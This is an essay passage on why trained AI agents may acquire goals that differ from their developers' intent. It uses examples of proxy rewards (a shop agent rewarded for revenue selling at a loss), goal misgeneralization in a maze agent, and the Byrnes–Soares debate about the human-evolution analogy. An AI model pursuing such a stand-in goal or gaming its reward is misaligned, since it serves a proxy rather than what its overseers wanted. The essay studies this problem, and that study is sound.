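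Many tasks have no such test. Byrnes points out that programs can judge chess games, video games and formal proofs with near-perfect accuracy, but no comparable program exists for law, military strategy or running a business. A developer might reward an agent's legal advice based on a lawyer's rating, which is a stand-in for the quality of the advice even if the lawyer gives it within a minute. So developers may need stand-ins for reasons that have little to do with delay.

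Longer tasks bring back the difficulty with selection. Suppose a developer wants an agent to run a shop profitably for years. Waiting for the accounts would make training extremely slow, so the developer rewards the agent each week for its sales revenue. The agent buys mugs for £6 each. At £10 it sells 100 a week, for £1,000 in revenue and a £400 profit. At £5.50 it sells 200, for £1,100 in revenue and a £100 loss. Training on weekly revenue would therefore teach it to sell at a loss. Developers have already added intermediate rewards for gold in Dota and for an agent's own comments on its progress, partly because learning from final results alone was slow.

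The shop's developer is still better off than natural selection was, because the flaw is easy to see and a weekly reward for profit would fix it. The developer could also train the model on short tasks with reliable results, and hope that a model which has read about business will plan sensibly over a year. But those plans would be only as good as the model's beliefs, and with few finished years to examine, the developer would have trouble checking either the plans or the weekly reward.

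Near rewards also don't have to change which behaviour is best, if they follow the potential rule of Ng, Harada and Russell and the agent still gets a reward for the final result. A developer who keeps the final reward, even if it arrives late and counts for little at first, therefore avoids part of selection's problem, but one who drops it because it takes too long is in much the same position as Ev.

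### Rewards and goals

Byrnes stresses that a learner doesn't necessarily want its reward. Cocaine would give him an intense reward, but he doesn't want to take it. The policy-gradient rule helps explain this, because the reward only determines how strongly training reinforces each action. The network doesn't have to represent the reward at all.

This helps both sides of the dispute. A developer who adds a weekly reward won't necessarily get an agent that cares about weekly rewards, so short-term rewards are less worrying than the comparison with human drives suggests. But scoring every episode by the true objective doesn't guarantee an agent that cares about that objective either.

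In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In training, it had been rewarded as soon as it reached the cheese, but going to the corner always earned the same reward. The mistake therefore did not come from delayed or rare rewards, or from confounding by a long chain of other actions.

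Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem in which delay, oddly, would make the right answer easier to find. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the agent when the lamp is on. An agent that wants light and one that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can, so a process that judges only their behaviour can't tell them apart. The timing of the reward does distinguish the two goals, since the reward comes with the light and not with the press, but training may still fail to use that information.

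So an AI could end up with the wrong goal even if its developers never had to use a near reward. The explanation from learning removes one reason to expect AI to resemble humans in this respect, at least on short tasks. Limited time to think, and training situations in which different goals lead to the same behaviour, are still reasons to expect it.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares calls it uncontroversial that people don't optimise for fitness. He says he would refuse an offer to replace his enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves fitness better, even if the change made him no less attractive to mates. He accepts that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since selection would probably have found it already. His more controversial claim is that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care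 about fitness would not be very good.

He also considers an optimistic reply. An AI's mind has to be limited, so it will have to pursue its objective through nearer goals. It will also live among other intelligent beings who treat it better if they can trust it. Similar pressures made people kind and honest, so perhaps they will do the same for AI. Soares calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human kindness comes from, but he leaves his reasons for another time. The explanation from learning supports only the first part of the reply. It suggests that a limited learner may need nearer goals, but gives little reason to think an AI's would be the same as people's.

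The explanation also accounts for only part of the history that Soares describes. It can show why apes wanted food instead of descendants, but not why people kept their old desires after they learned about fitness. People can now plan to have as many descendants as possible, but few do. Byrnes remarks that people who cared most about fitness would be bidding their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors.

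People have understood natural selection for only six or seven generations, far too few for selection to have changed their desires much. If sperm banks lasted for thousands of years, selection would presumably favour men with an unusual wish to donate. An AI need not be in the same position as people today, because developers can keep training it long after it has learned what they want. But the extra training would change its goal only if it included situations in which the intended goal and the stand-in called for different actions.
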